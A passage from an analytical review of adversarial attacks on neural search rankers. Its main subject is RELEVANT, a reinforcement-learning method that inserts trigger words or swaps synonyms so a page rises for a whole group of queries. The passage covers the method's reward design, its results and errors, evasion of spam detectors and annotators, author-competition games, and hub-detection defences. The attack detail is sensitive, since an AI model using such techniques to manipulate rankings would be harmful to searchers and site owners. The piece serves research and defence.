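Here f̃ is the surrogate's relevance score, d⁺ is a document from the first k, d⁻ is one from the rest, and η is a margin, set to 1. If d⁺ scores 2.0 and d⁻ scores 1.5, the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the two scores apart. Once the gap reaches 1, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training.

With k = 1, this scheme discards most of the information in the list. The documents at ranks 2 and 98 both count as irrelevant, so the surrogate never learns which one the target ranks higher. But the attacked documents start near rank 98 and must outrank these "irrelevant" documents to move up. *Order-Disorder* kept more of the order. Its surrogate learned from about 400 pairs of passages per query, mostly from the top 25 results, with the passage that the target ranked higher treated as the better one.

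The surrogate in RELEVANT is slightly worse at search than the target. On MS MARCO, its MRR@10 is 35.40, against the target's 38.61. On ClueWeb09, its nDCG@20, which rewards a ranker for putting relevant documents high in the first 20 results, is 24.95 against 27.53. These scores don't measure how closely the two models agree on the order of documents, and Liu and colleagues don't report the overlap between their rankings. Close agreement is hard to reach even between near-identical models. In *Order-Disorder*, two rankers trained the same way from different random starting points shared only 75.3% of their top ten results.

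### Editing as a series of decisions

RELEVANT treats the edits as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a task in which each choice changes the situation for the next one. The state is the current version of the document, and an action is one edit, which produces the next state. After each edit the program receives a reward from the surrogate.

The attack has two versions. The trigger version adds one word per step to the start of the document over a five-step episode. The substitution version replaces one word per step for 50 steps. On MS MARCO, where documents average 408 words, 50 replacements change about an eighth of the text.

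The program multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay. The first word of a trigger gets 66% of the credit for a reward four steps later. In the substitution version, the first replacement gets 0.6% of the credit for a reward at the last step, so training barely encourages early replacements that help only at the end.

A small neural network, the policy, turns the current state into a probability for each possible action. RELEVANT trains the policy with REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement-learning methods. The program runs an episode, adds up the discounted rewards, and adjusts the network in the direction

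Σ ∇ log π(a | s) · R,

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, R is the reward, and the sum runs over the steps of all the sampled episodes. An action followed by a high reward becomes more likely, and an action followed by a penalty becomes less likely.

REINFORCE assumes that the program draws its actions at random according to these probabilities, which lets it find better actions. Liu and colleagues write that RELEVANT takes the word with the highest probability. Taken literally, this means the program never picks the second most probable word unless an update happens to make that word the most probable. They may have drawn words at random in training and taken the top word only in the final run, but the paper doesn't specify this.

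### The reward

RELEVANT sets a series of small goals so that the program gets a signal well before the document reaches a good rank. For each query q in the group, it picks an anchor, a document currently ranked just above the target document. The program then computes the score gap f̃(q, d) − f̃(q, anchor), which is positive if the edited document d has overtaken the anchor.

If the gap is negative for even one query, the reward is a fixed penalty, −ξ. Otherwise the reward is the largest gap in the group plus a term for naturalness.

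Suppose a group has three queries and an edit produces gaps of +0.4, +0.1 and −0.05. The document has overtaken its anchor for the first two queries but narrowly missed for the third, so the reward is −ξ. A slightly different edit raises the third gap by 0.07, to +0.02, and leaves the other two unchanged. Every gap is now positive, so the edit succeeds for the whole group and the reward is 0.4 plus the naturalness term.

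The table adds two more edits and shows how the program would value all four if it used the average gap instead.

| Edit | Gaps for the three queries | RELEVANT's reward | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4, +0.1, −0.05 | −ξ | 0.15 |
| B | +0.4, +0.1, +0.02 | 0.4 + naturalness | 0.17 |
| C | +0.3, +0.3, +0.3 | 0.3 + naturalness | 0.30 |
| D | −2, −2, −2 | −ξ | −2 |

A and B have nearly the same average, so a program that maximised the average would gain little by improving the result for the third query. *Topic-FlipRAG* maximises an average relevance score over the group, so it could do poorly on a few difficult queries if the others improved enough. RELEVANT is penalised for doing this, which suits an attacker who wants the document to rise for every query and matches QSR@100.

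Once every gap is positive, however, the reward depends only on the best query. If edits B and C are equally natural, B earns more, although C helps two of the three queries far more and would suit a seller better. The program should therefore learn to get past every anchor, however narrowly, and then concentrate on the query that is easiest to improve.

The penalty also doesn't reflect how close an edit came to succeeding, so A earns the same as D. A program that fails for all 20 queries gets no extra reward for an edit that leaves it failing for only one. Liu and colleagues used scores instead of ranks to avoid rewards that are too rare to learn from. The gate partly brings that problem back, especially for the first word of a trigger, which has to improve the document's position for a whole group of queries by itself.

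The anchors make up for some of this. If the document has made no progress on its worst query, the anchor is only one place above it. If the smallest improvement in the group is more than one place, the anchor moves to five places above, and if it is more than five, to ten places above. The query with the least improvement therefore sets the goal for all the others, and the document has to keep climbing on that query for the program to keep earning rewards. The paper doesn't specify whether the program measures improvement from the previous step or from the start of the episode. In the second case, a document that had gained six places on its worst query would have to rise ten more on every query with each new word.

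The naturalness term is meant to make the edits hard to notice. For triggers, it combines a language model's estimate of how fluent the words are with BERT's estimate of whether the trigger and the document read as neighbouring passages of one text. For substitutions, it is the similarity in meaning between the original and the changed document. The program receives the term only when it passes the gate, so naturalness does not affect its reward when an edit fails.

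Liu and colleagues removed the naturalness term from the reward in one experiment, but they never tried rewarding the program for the average gap or the smallest one. Their results therefore can't show how much of RELEVANT's success comes from the gate, or whether rewarding the program for the best query helped or hurt.

### Combining the signals of a group

At each step, the policy must choose one edit for all the queries. In the trigger version, the program puts a placeholder where the next word will go and computes the gradient of the surrogate's loss for each query. It multiplies this gradient by the vector of each word in the surrogate's vocabulary to estimate how much that word would help or harm the document for that query. The program then adds up each word's estimates across all the queries and passes the totals to the policy network, which picks the word.

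These numbers can be positive or negative, so they can cancel out when added. A word that would help with "hiking shoe" but hurt with "shoes for running" ends up near zero, while a word that helps a little with both ends up with a higher total. This favours words that the queries share. A query with unusually large gradients can still outweigh several others, because the program doesn't put the numbers on a common scale before adding them.

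The substitution version chooses which word of the document to replace by giving each word an importance score. For each query, it squares the length of the word's gradient, then adds up these squares over the queries. Because squares can't be negative, the scores never cancel. A word therefore still gets a high total when raising the document's rank for one query would require the opposite change from raising it for another, even though no single replacement can do both.

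The program uses the total to choose where to edit. It takes the replacement word from a set of word vectors that other researchers adjusted so that synonyms lie close together. The paper doesn't explain how the program chooses among several synonyms.

### Results against a fixed ranker

The target was a BERT ranker that Liu and colleagues had trained on human relevance labels. It ranked the 100 BM25 candidates for each query. With ten target documents per group, the ClueWeb09 test covered 500 documents, a quarter as many as the MS MARCO test. Every baseline had the same word limit as RELEVANT.

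The comparison included single-query attacks adapted to work on groups. PAT and HotFlip, a general method for attacking language models, used the sum of the surrogate's losses over all the queries. PRADA averaged the importance of each word over the group. The comparison also included the two versions of term spamming and a baseline that substitutes synonyms for the words with the highest TFIDF scores.

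| Method | MS MARCO: QSR@100 | Average boost | Top-ten rate | ClueWeb09: QSR@100 | Average boost | Top-ten rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELEVANT, trigger | 48.6% | 36.7 | 6.5% | 70.0% | 32.1 | 4.7% |
| Query words added at the start | 33.9% | 32.6 | 4.3% | 50.8% | 23.6 | 2.3% |
| PAT, adapted | 27.5% | 21.6 | 1.3% | 40.1% | 18.5 | 0.0% |
| HotFlip, adapted | 9.6% | 8.5 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 6.0 | 0.0% |
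| RELEVANT, substitution | 40.1% | 27.8 | 1.5% | 56.4% | 26.5 | 1.4% |
| Query words written over the text | 18.6% | 18.6 | 0.8% | 46.1% | 16.8 | 0.8% |
| PRADA, adapted | 15.3% | 16.9 | 0.4% | 46.0% | 15.6 | 0.3% |
| TFIDF substitution | 5.8% | 6.9 | 0.2% | 6.2% | 4.3 | 0.0% |

RELEVANT comes first in every column among the trigger methods and among the substitution methods, but its lead over plain query words depends a lot on the measure. On MS MARCO, adding random query words lifts 94.9% of documents for at least half their queries, and RELEVANT's trigger lifts 100%. For three quarters of the queries, the rates are 87.9% and 93.4%. The difference is large only when the document must rise for all 20 queries, where the rates are 33.9% and 48.6%. The gate in the reward also requires a rise for all 20.

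On MS MARCO, RELEVANT moves a document from near rank 98 to around rank 61, and random query words move it to around rank 65. A searcher wouldn't see the document at either rank. The top-ten rate is more worrying for a search engine, and RELEVANT raises it from 4.3% to 6.5%, though more than nine in ten attempts still fail to put the document on the first page.

On ClueWeb09 the trigger lifts every document for at least three quarters of its queries, and it beats random query words by a wider margin, 8.5 places. Most methods move documents fewer places there than on MS MARCO. Liu and colleagues suggest that the uncleaned web pages contain so much noise that a few extra words affect the ranker less.

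Triggers beat substitutions although they change a tenth as many words. A trigger can use any word in the vocabulary, while a substitution must be a synonym of a word already on the page. Liu and colleagues add that new words at the start may let the ranker match query and document more directly.

### Is the learning necessary?

The random query words are a weak baseline because the attacker draws five words from the group's queries once, without checking whether they work. A spammer who already has the surrogate could draw 100 such sets, score each for the whole group and keep the best. Liu and colleagues didn't try this, so the 15-point lead on QSR@100 may partly come from choosing words rather than drawing them blindly.

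In one example from the paper, a group of queries about all-inclusive resorts, RELEVANT's trigger moved a resort hotel's page from an average rank of 98.5 to 18.3, while PAT's moved it to 31.6. Three of the four words in RELEVANT's trigger were the topic's keywords in their natural order, so a spammer could have guessed those three without a surrogate model.

Work on single queries also suggests that neural rankers respond strongly to a few obvious words. *One Word is Enough* finds that inserting or substituting a single word related to the query can affect the ranking. In *Order-Disorder*, placing the whole query in front of a passage raised it by 945 places on average in a list of 1,000 against MiniLM, one of the target rankers. PAT, the gradient-based method, gained 373 places, and its main advantage was that it was much harder to spot.

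Choosing trigger words is harder for a group of queries, because five words can't contain 20 queries. A method that weighs all the queries together should help most here, and a trigger made of well-chosen topic keywords is a sensible solution. But the published comparison doesn't show whether finding such a trigger requires reinforcement learning.

### The place and number of edits

The trigger works best at the start of the document. On MS MARCO, moving it to the middle lowers QSR@100 from 48.6% to 27.5%, and moving it to the end lowers it to 25.2%. PAT's score falls in the same order, from 27.5% to 18.9% and 16.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the beginning of a document matters most in matching it to the query.

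BERT's input limit may explain part of the drop. BERT accepts only 512 word pieces, and many MS MARCO documents are longer than that, so a trigger at the end may fall outside the ranker's input. In *Order-Disorder*, which used short passages, PAT did about as well at the end as at the start, bringing 17.2% and 15.2% of passages into the top 100. But the limit can't explain the whole drop, because triggers in the middle did almost as badly as those at the end, and the middle of an average MS MARCO document is well within the limit.

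The success of substitution attacks depends heavily on how many words are replaced. RELEVANT's QSR@100 falls from 40.1% with 50 replacements to 31.3% with 30 and 12.5% with ten. PRADA's falls from 15.3% to 10.5% and 4.6%. RELEVANT does nearly as well with ten replacements as PRADA does with 50.

All these figures come from re-ranking documents that BM25 had already retrieved. The paper doesn't mention running BM25 again after the edit. A trigger made of query words should also help a document at that first stage, but a substitution might remove a word that got the document retrieved. If an attacker replaces "shoe" with "footwear", BM25 could stop retrieving the document for searches that contain "shoe", and the neural ranker would then never score it.

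### What detectors and readers notice

The strongest argument for RELEVANT over random query words is that its edits are harder to notice. The spam detector and the annotators caught term spamming but had more trouble detecting RELEVANT's edits. The annotators saw 50 documents per method and also rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | Flagged by the detector, loosest to strictest | Rated as untouched | Fluency |
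|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | not reported | 89% | 4.68 |
| RELEVANT, trigger | 6.4% to 38.3% | 82% | 4.21 |
| PAT, adapted | 8.0% to 46.2% | 73% | 3.85 |
| Query words added at the start | 24.7% to 80.2% | 5% | 2.35 |
| RELEVANT, substitution | 4.5% to 25.6% | 75% | 4.13 |
| PRADA, adapted | 11.2% to 50.5% | 62% | 3.56 |

The difference between RELEVANT's triggers and random query words is too large to be due to chance. An engine that removed every page its annotators found suspicious would remove nearly all the pages with random query words, but fewer than one in five of those with RELEVANT's triggers. Online grammar checkers gave broadly similar results. Grammarly found an average of 63 problems in pages with RELEVANT's trigger, 85 in pages with random query words and 56 in the original pages.

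RELEVANT's lead over PAT is less certain. The gap between 82% and 73% amounts to four or five documents out of 50, which chance could easily produce. The annotators also agreed only moderately about RELEVANT's triggers, with a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Liu and colleagues don't report how often the detector flags unaltered documents, so its results lack a baseline. At the strictest setting, it flags 38.3% of the documents with RELEVANT's trigger. If it also flagged 30% of unaltered documents, the trigger would barely raise suspicion, and that setting would be useless to a search engine. If it flagged only 2%, the trigger would be fairly easy to detect.

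The naturalness term accounts for much of the concealment. When it is removed, the share of documents that annotators thought were unaltered falls from 82% to 14% for triggers and from 75% to 34% for substitutions. But the average boost on MS MARCO rises from 36.7 to 39.2 places for triggers and from 27.8 to 33.7 for substitutions.

### Does the surrogate have to resemble the target?

Liu and colleagues take the small gap between their black-box and white-box results as evidence that the surrogate is a good enough stand-in. The gap is even smaller for substitutions on MS MARCO, which reach a QSR@100 of 40.1% against the target and 40.8% against the surrogate. On ClueWeb09, triggers do slightly better in the black-box setting (70.0%) than in the white-box setting (69.5%). Having less information about the target shouldn't help an attacker, so differences of about half a point are probably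 noise.

But both of those models are versions of BERT, while *Order-Disorder* tested two targets that resemble the surrogate to different degrees. PAT's average boost fell 11%, from 472 places on the surrogate to 417 on BERT-Large, a larger relative of the surrogate. It fell 23%, from 486 to 373, on MiniLM, which differs more from the surrogate in design and training. When the attack on MiniLM used a surrogate that imitated BERT-Large, the boost was 269 places.

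The drop is steeper when the target is a different type of model. Gong and colleagues built PAT triggers with a BERT ranker and used them to promote opposing documents on the PROCON questions. The documents rose for 37.9% of the queries when the target was the same ranker and for 16.4% when it was Contriever, a dense retriever. Placing one of the group's queries at the start of each document, which requires no surrogate, worked better against Contriever, raising the documents for 25.5% of the queries. A dense retriever is an extreme case, and RELEVANT's policy might transfer better than PAT. Still, a method that outperforms adding query words against BERT may not do so against a different target.

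Researchers also disagree about whether the attacker needs to imitate the target. *EMPRA* (2024), another attack on neural rankers, compares surrogates trained on the target's own rankings with generic public rankers, and finds the difference too small to justify training a surrogate. In *Order-Disorder*, imitation helped. Triggers made with an imitation of MiniLM brought 10.2% of passages into MiniLM's top 50, compared with 2.4% for triggers made with a BERT ranker trained only on public data. The two attacks work differently, so both findings may be right. If *EMPRA*'s result held for topic attacks, a search engine couldn't protect itself by watching for people who send thousands of queries to copy its ranker.

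### Errors in the paper and missing details

Two tables in Liu and colleagues' paper report different results for the substitution version on ClueWeb09. The main results give a top-ten rate of 1.4% and a top-five rate of 0.4%, while the comparison with white-box access gives 2.4% and 1.4%. All other figures in the comparison match the main results. The higher figures are probably correct, because the main table marks the 0.4% as a significant improvement over the best baseline, yet the version of term spamming that overwrites text reaches 0.5%. A rate of 1.4% would make the mark accurate. If the rates count documents, each difference is five of the 500 documents, too few to affect the comparison between methods.

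A second slip matters more for rebuilding the attack. The naturalness term for triggers has two weights, 0.8 and 0.1. The formula gives 0.8 to the language model's fluency score, but the sentence below it gives 0.8 to semantic consistency, which BERT's score for neighbouring passages measures. *Order-Disorder*, from which RELEVANT takes the BERT score, gave 0.8 to consistency and 0.1 to fluency, so the sentence is more likely to be right than the formula. The paper also omits the value of the penalty ξ, which determines how strongly the program avoids failing on a single query, and the number of queries needed to train the surrogate.

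Released code would settle these questions. Liu and colleagues give the address of a public repository, but its introductory page, ict-bigdatalab's *TARA*, describes the project as still "in the process of being organized". In 2025, Gong and colleagues left a method they call "topic-IR-attack" out of the baselines for *Topic-FlipRAG* because its "incomplete implementation prevents reliable replication". The name and their description fit RELEVANT and hardly any other published attack. They compared their topic attack with adapted single-query attacks instead, so their results don't show which of the two topic attacks is stronger.

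Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of RELEVANT since then, so its published success rates still rest on the experiments of the group that designed it. Members of that group used reinforcement learning again in *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, whose attack combines edits to words, phrases and sentences, but they returned to one query per document. In 2026, *Led to Mislead* compared a new single-query attack with several earlier ones, but not with RELEVANT.

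## What happens when the search engine and rival authors respond

RELEVANT achieved its success rates against a fixed ranker and competing pages that nobody edited. In practice, search engines retrain their rankers as the web changes, and owners whose pages drop in the rankings may rewrite them to regain their positions. Liu and colleagues ran three further tests in which the ranker changed during the attack. Nachimovsky and colleagues studied the rival authors using a mathematical model and the student contests.

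### Retraining the ranker

Each of the three tests has four update stages. At each stage, the target ranker receives more training, and the attacker then trains the surrogate for one more pass over new rankings from the target. RELEVANT, PAT, PRADA and HotFlip keep adjusting their edits, but the documents with added or overwritten query words stay unchanged.

The test with added documents starts from 60% of the collection and adds 10% at each stage. The test with removed documents deletes a random 10% instead. The remaining test simulates a search engine's defense against attacks. Whenever an attacked document climbs more than 20 places, Liu and colleagues treat it as abnormal and add it to the negative examples, which the ranker is trained to score low.

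The table gives QSR@100 and average boost on MS MARCO after the fourth stage, next to the results for the fixed ranker.

| Method | Fixed ranker | Documents added | Documents removed | Attacked documents fed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELEVANT, trigger | 48.6%, 36.7 | 37.7%, 34.2 | 66.2%, 55.3 | 19.8%, 17.4 |
| Query words added at the start | 33.9%, 32.6 | 31.0%, 30.1 | 53.5%, 46.2 | 9.3%, 7.2 |
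| PAT, adapted | 27.5%, 21.6 | 21.5%, 18.3 | 39.6%, 32.8 | 9.8%, 8.6 |
| RELEVANT, substitution | 40.1%, 27.8 | 40.9%, 24.3 | 57.3%, 40.2 | 12.8%, 11.0 |
| PRADA, adapted | 15.3%, 16.9 | 14.2%, 14.0 | 27.3%, 26.9 | 6.2%, 5.8 |

Feeding the attacked documents back weakens the attacks by far the most. RELEVANT's trigger loses more than half of its QSR@100 and average boost, so a page that began near rank 98 ends near rank 81. The trigger's top-ten rate drops from 6.5% to 0.8%. Plain query words lose nearly three quarters of their QSR@100 and no longer bring any page into the top ten.

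Part of the gap between those two methods comes from the test setup. RELEVANT can try new words after each update, while the spammed pages keep the words that the ranker has just learned to penalize. A real spammer could use new query words each time. That might not help much if the ranker has learned to penalize any page that opens with a string of query words, but Liu and colleagues didn't test spam with new words.

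The experiment also made the 20-place rule look more accurate than it would be on the real web. In the experiment, every page the rule caught had been attacked. On the web, a page may climb 20 places because its owner improved it or because an event made it relevant, and training on such pages as negatives would teach the ranker to demote good results. Liu and colleagues don't report how well the target ranker searched after the four stages, so we don't know whether the defence made search worse. Nor do they specify whether a page must climb 20 places for one query or on average over the group. If one query is enough, a page aimed at 20 queries has 20 chances of being caught. An attacker who knew the rule could also avoid it by climbing slowly, since four stages of 19 places each would take a page from rank 98 to rank 22.

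On ClueWeb09, the same test contradicts the paper's summary that RELEVANT "still performs best". Adapted PAT, a single-query method, has the highest QSR@100 at 36.2%, ahead of RELEVANT's substitutions at 35.8% and its trigger at 30.8%. PAT's average boost is also slightly larger than the trigger's, 11.2 places to 10.8, although the paper marks both trigger figures as significant improvements over the best baseline. RELEVANT's trigger keeps its lead at the looser levels, with 68.3% against 62.4% at QSR@75. PAT's 36.2% may be an error, since PAT scored only 32.1% in the milder test with added documents. If it is right, the advantage of training on the whole query group disappeared on this dataset once the engine began to learn from the attack.

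Adding documents slightly weakens most attack methods, which Liu and colleagues attribute to fiercer competition. But the collection starts at 60% of its full size and grows to 100% in four steps of 10%, so by the last stage the attacked pages should face the same competitors as in the test with a fixed collection. A likelier cause is that the target model was trained in stages and the surrogate, which got only one training pass per stage, fell behind it.

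Removing documents helps the attacker, raising the share of RELEVANT's trigger pages in the top ten from 6.5% to 15.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because fewer relevant documents remain to compete with. Removal alone doesn't lift every edited page much, since the weak method of swapping high-TFIDF words gained only 1.7 more places than before. A topic with few good pages, such as a niche product or a little-known person, should therefore be easier to capture than a crowded one.

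### A game between authors

Liu and colleagues added documents whose authors knew nothing of the attack, but real competitors can read the pages that outrank theirs and respond. Nachimovsky and colleagues model this as a game between n authors who compete for m queries. Each author writes one document and divides its emphasis among the queries. The document is represented as a list of m numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to at most 1, so a page with (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives half its text to the first query.

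The model uses a single-peaked ranker, whose score for a query rises with the page's emphasis on that query up to a value p and falls beyond it. With p = 0.5, a page that gives half its text to a query scores higher than one that gives it 70%. The fall represents the penalty that search engines impose on keyword stuffing. An author's payoff is the number of queries for which their document ranks first, and authors who tie share the query.

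In a stable state, which game theorists call a pure Nash equilibrium, no author can do better by changing only their own document. With one query, a stable state always exists, since everyone can write at the peak. With several queries, one always exists if there are at least as many authors as queries. For example, with three shops, three queries and a peak of 0.6, the shops can divide their emphasis among the queries as (0.6, 0.4, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0, 0.6). Each shop comes first for one query and puts its remaining 0.4 into a query that another shop wins, so no shop can take a second query without giving up its lead in the first. The arrangement that Nachimovsky and colleagues sketch for this case leaves the remaining 0.4 unused, and it isn't stable. A shop facing (0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6) could switch from (0.6, 0, 0) to (0.4, 0.6, 0), keep its own query and tie for another.

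With fewer authors than queries, a stable state exists only if

p ≤ 1 / ⌈2m/n − 1⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The proof rests on two conditions that every stable state must meet. The top page for each query must have reached the peak, because otherwise a rival could overtake it with slightly more emphasis. And no author may be the sole winner of more than one query, since such an author could usually cut back on both and spend the saving on another.

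The bound then follows by counting. At most n queries can have a sole winner, and each of the other m − n needs at least two pages at the peak, so there are at least n + 2(m − n) = 2m − n places to fill at the peak. One author can fill at most ⌊1/p⌋ of them, the number of times p fits into a whole page, so n authors can fill them all only if ⌊1/p⌋ is at least 2m/n − 1.

In an MS MARCO group of 20 queries, two authors can reach a stable state only if the peak is at most 1/19, meaning the ranker stops rewarding further emphasis on a query once about 5% of the page's text concerns it. Five authors need a peak of at most 1/7, and ten need at most 1/3. A ranker that always prefers the page with the most emphasis has a peak of 1, so a stable state requires at least 20 authors.

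Authors may never reach a stable state, even where one exists. Nachimovsky and colleagues show this with two authors, three queries and a peak of 0.5. It would be stable for both to write (0.5, 0.5, 0) and win one and a half queries each, but they start elsewhere and take turns picking the best reply to the other's page.

| Step | Author A's page | Author B's page | Queries A wins | Queries B wins |
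|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.3, 0.4, 0) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 2 | 1 |
| B rewrites | (0.3, 0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0 | 3 |
| A rewrites | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 2 | 1 |
| B rewrites | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0, 0.4, 0.3) | 1 | 2 |

The last row is the starting position, but with the authors swapped, as well as the first and third queries. Three more rewrites of the same kind restore the starting position, so the cycle can repeat forever.

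In this model, a page that wins every query in a group keeps its lead only until a rival responds. B wins all three queries for only one step, because a page that covers all three puts little emphasis on each, and A needs to beat it on only two. Published tests of topic attacks don't include this response. But the model treats emphasis as a share of the text, while RELEVANT's trigger adds only five words and still raises a page's ranking for many queries, so an attacker may not face the same trade-off as an honest author.

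### How a search engine could calm the game

Nachimovsky and colleagues suggest that the search engine might have to step in because the authors may not settle on their own. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz (2024), in *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games*, note that the game is a version of Colonel Blotto, a 1921 problem in which commanders divide their troops among battlefields and the larger force takes each field. They propose that the engine leave the ranker unchanged and add a few fixed documents of its own to the collection. These documents set a minimum emphasis that an author must reach to come first for a query, much as a reserve price sets a minimum bid in an auction.

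Suppose two authors compete for five queries and the peak is 0.5. The bound for this case is 1/4, so no stable state exists. If the engine's documents set a threshold of 1/3 for every query, each author can give a third of a page to three queries, so that together they cover all five and tie on one. Neither gains by shifting emphasis, because any query that falls below a third goes to the engine's document. Two fixed documents are enough here, and Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz prove that the engine never needs more of them than there are authors, however many queries there are. With a uniform threshold, authors who keep choosing their best reply also reach a stable state.

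The same threshold would limit a topic attack in the model. A document can't devote a third of its text to each of more than three queries, so it can't rank first for more than three. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz don't make this argument, since they study authors who promote their own content, not malicious attackers. The argument fails if an attacker can raise a page's score without devoting text to the query, as gradient-based triggers are designed to do.

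Later theory keeps some of the same simplifications. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) judges ranking functions by how stable the competition is and how varied the results are, and assumes that publishers know how the ranker works. *CSP* (2025), a simulator for ranking competitions, builds each game around a single query. The student contests are therefore still unusual evidence of how people behave when they compete for several queries and can't see the ranker.

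### What the students did

Nachimovsky and colleagues recruited 84 students from an information retrieval course. They ran four competitions of ten rounds each over the same 30 topics, with three queries per topic. Two competitions ranked pages with BERT and two with LambdaMART, the feature-based ranker. For each ranker, one competition allowed generative AI tools and the other didn't. Every game had five players. Two or three were students and the rest were programs, most of which wrote their pages with GPT-3.5. The students didn't know about the programs. Before each round, they saw all the previous round's pages and their rankings for each query, and could then revise their own page of up to 150 words.

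The table shows how many of its three queries each winning page won. The bottom row shows the results expected by chance, calculated as if five equally good pages competed and the rankings for the three queries were independent.

| Competition | Won one query | Won two | Won all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based ranker, AI tools allowed | 17.9% | 17.0% | 65.1% |
| Feature-based ranker, no AI tools | 17.7% | 15.2% | 67.0% |
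| BERT, AI tools allowed | 62.9% | 28.5% | 8.6% |
| BERT, no AI tools | 65.7% | 27.6% | 6.7% |
| Chance, with unrelated rankings | 78.7% | 19.7% | 1.6% |

The BERT results are much closer to chance than to the feature-based results, and the winners' ranks for their other queries look even more like chance. A page that won only one query under BERT had an average rank of 3.4 or 3.5 for the other two, while a rank drawn at random from second to fifth would average 3.5. An author whose page won for one wording of a question could infer almost nothing from that about how it would do on the others.

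The feature-based ranker probably behaves more evenly across the queries because four of its nine features, such as page length and the variety of words on the page, don't depend on the query. An author who improves those features gains for all three queries at once. The BERT score is one of the other five features, so the comparison is between BERT alone and BERT combined with steadier signals. Mixing in such signals may make unmanipulated pages rank more consistently, but it may also give a topic attacker an easy way to raise a page's rank for the whole group of queries.

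Students mostly imitated winning pages. Of 44 prompts that students shared, 24 gave the AI tool at least one winning page from the previous round. In the rounds before a losing page won, its measured features moved towards those of the winners, as in earlier contests for a single query. The winners' own features kept changing, whereas they had held steady in the earlier contests. Pages also grew longer and more varied, while competition for a single query had made them less varied. Few pages became obvious spam. At least three of five judges found keyword stuffing in 9% of the pages written without AI tools and 6% of those written with them, though the students had been warned of a penalty for it.

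The theorem does not predict that the winners would keep changing. With five players and three queries, there are more authors than queries, so the model guarantees a stable state whatever the peak. Nachimovsky and colleagues also point out that neither ranker was single-peaked, and the students never learned how the rankers worked, while the theorem assumes that authors know the peak. The payoff also differed from the model's, because students earned bonus points based on the middle of their three ranks. A page that came first for two queries therefore gained nothing from the third, as one student noted in a prompt to the AI tool. And since all three queries expressed the same need, a single sentence could serve them all, whereas authors in the model must divide a limited amount of emphasis among the queries.

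The contests did show that related queries provide useful information about one another. Nachimovsky and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which of the pages that hadn't come first in one round would win the next. The best classifier in each competition was 70% to 77% accurate when it used only features from the query in question. One that also used the rankings and winning pages for the other two queries was 80% to 90% accurate. The tests were small, with 3 to 39 queries per round, but a search engine has the same kind of information about every topic.

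### Whether breadth gives an attack away

An attack that promotes a document for many related queries at once might be easier to detect than a single-query attack, because it leaves a pattern across queries. The closest evidence comes from research on hubs, items that appear in the results of unusually many queries. Some hubs arise naturally in vector search, and attackers can create others. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, altered an image so that it came first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 text queries, while the most frequent natural hub came first for 102. Counting how often each item appears in results would expose an attack on that scale.

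A topic attack can go unnoticed if a detector only counts how often each document appears in search results. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, estimate that a normal document appears in the results of 2% to 5% of sampled queries, and a planted hub in 20% to 50% or more. If a system receives queries on 100 equally common topics, a document that appears for every query on just one of them has a rate of 1%, so by this count it looks less suspicious than a normal document.

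Habler and colleagues built an open-source scanner that goes beyond a plain count. It runs 10,000 sample queries, records the top 20 results for each, and gives more weight to high positions and close matches. It then measures how far each document's total lies above the median. It also groups the queries into clusters and measures how evenly a document's appearances spread over them:

spread = −Σ s log s / log C,

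where s is the share of the appearances that falls in one cluster, C is the number of clusters, and the sum runs over the clusters. A document that appears equally often in all clusters has a spread of 1, and a document that appears in only one has a spread of 0. Universal hubs, built to attract any query, averaged 0.92. Hubs aimed at one topic averaged 0.06, so the measure that best exposes a universal attack makes a topic attack look like an honest specialist page.

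In a direct test, Habler and colleagues planted ten topic hubs alongside 15 harmless documents that appear for all kinds of queries, and let the scanner flag ten items. It flagged none of the topic hubs, because the harmless documents filled all ten places. The topic hubs still outranked a randomly chosen harmless item 99.5% of the time. In a collection of 5,000 items, the size of their benchmarks, about 25 harmless items would score above a typical topic hub, few enough for a person to review. In a collection of a million, about 5,000 would.

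When Habler and colleagues limited the sample to queries on the attacked topic, the scanner found all ten. This is the best evidence that a defender can detect a topic attack by the range of queries it appears for, but it assumes that the defender knows which topic is under attack. Otherwise, the defender must scan every topic and review a list of suspects for each. A thorough, honest overview of a topic should also appear for most queries on it, and the test didn't include such pages as rivals. Only the two image benchmarks have topic labels, so the result probably concerns images, whose pixels an attacker can change more freely than the words of a page.

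On a million ordinary MS MARCO passages, no item scored above 10, while planted hubs had scored 13 to 17 in the small benchmarks. But Habler and colleagues didn't plant any hubs among the million passages, so the test doesn't show whether the scanner would detect them in a collection that large. They also acknowledge that an attacker who knows how the scanner works might avoid it.

Defences that change the ranking instead of raising an alarm have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested query-bank normalisation, which lowers the score of any item that lies close to many queries in a stored bank of typical ones. This cut the rate at which a universal hub came first from 85.1% to zero. But a hub aimed at one cluster of related queries came first for all of those queries without the defence and for 95.3% with it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the attacked cluster differing too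 much from the typical queries in the bank. The rate for a hub aimed at queries that share a word fell only from 28.6% to 22.9%.

Text collections don't seem to be safer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, planted vectors in the middle of more than 3,000 clusters of stored text, so that each vector covered a small region. They report that methods for reducing hubs either made search much less accurate or gave little protection, and that a filter stopped some versions of the attack but not others. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) describes a check that flags documents that repeatedly appear together in the results of different queries. This could catch an attacker who plants ten passages on a topic but not one who edits a single page, and the paper presents its detection results as exploratory.

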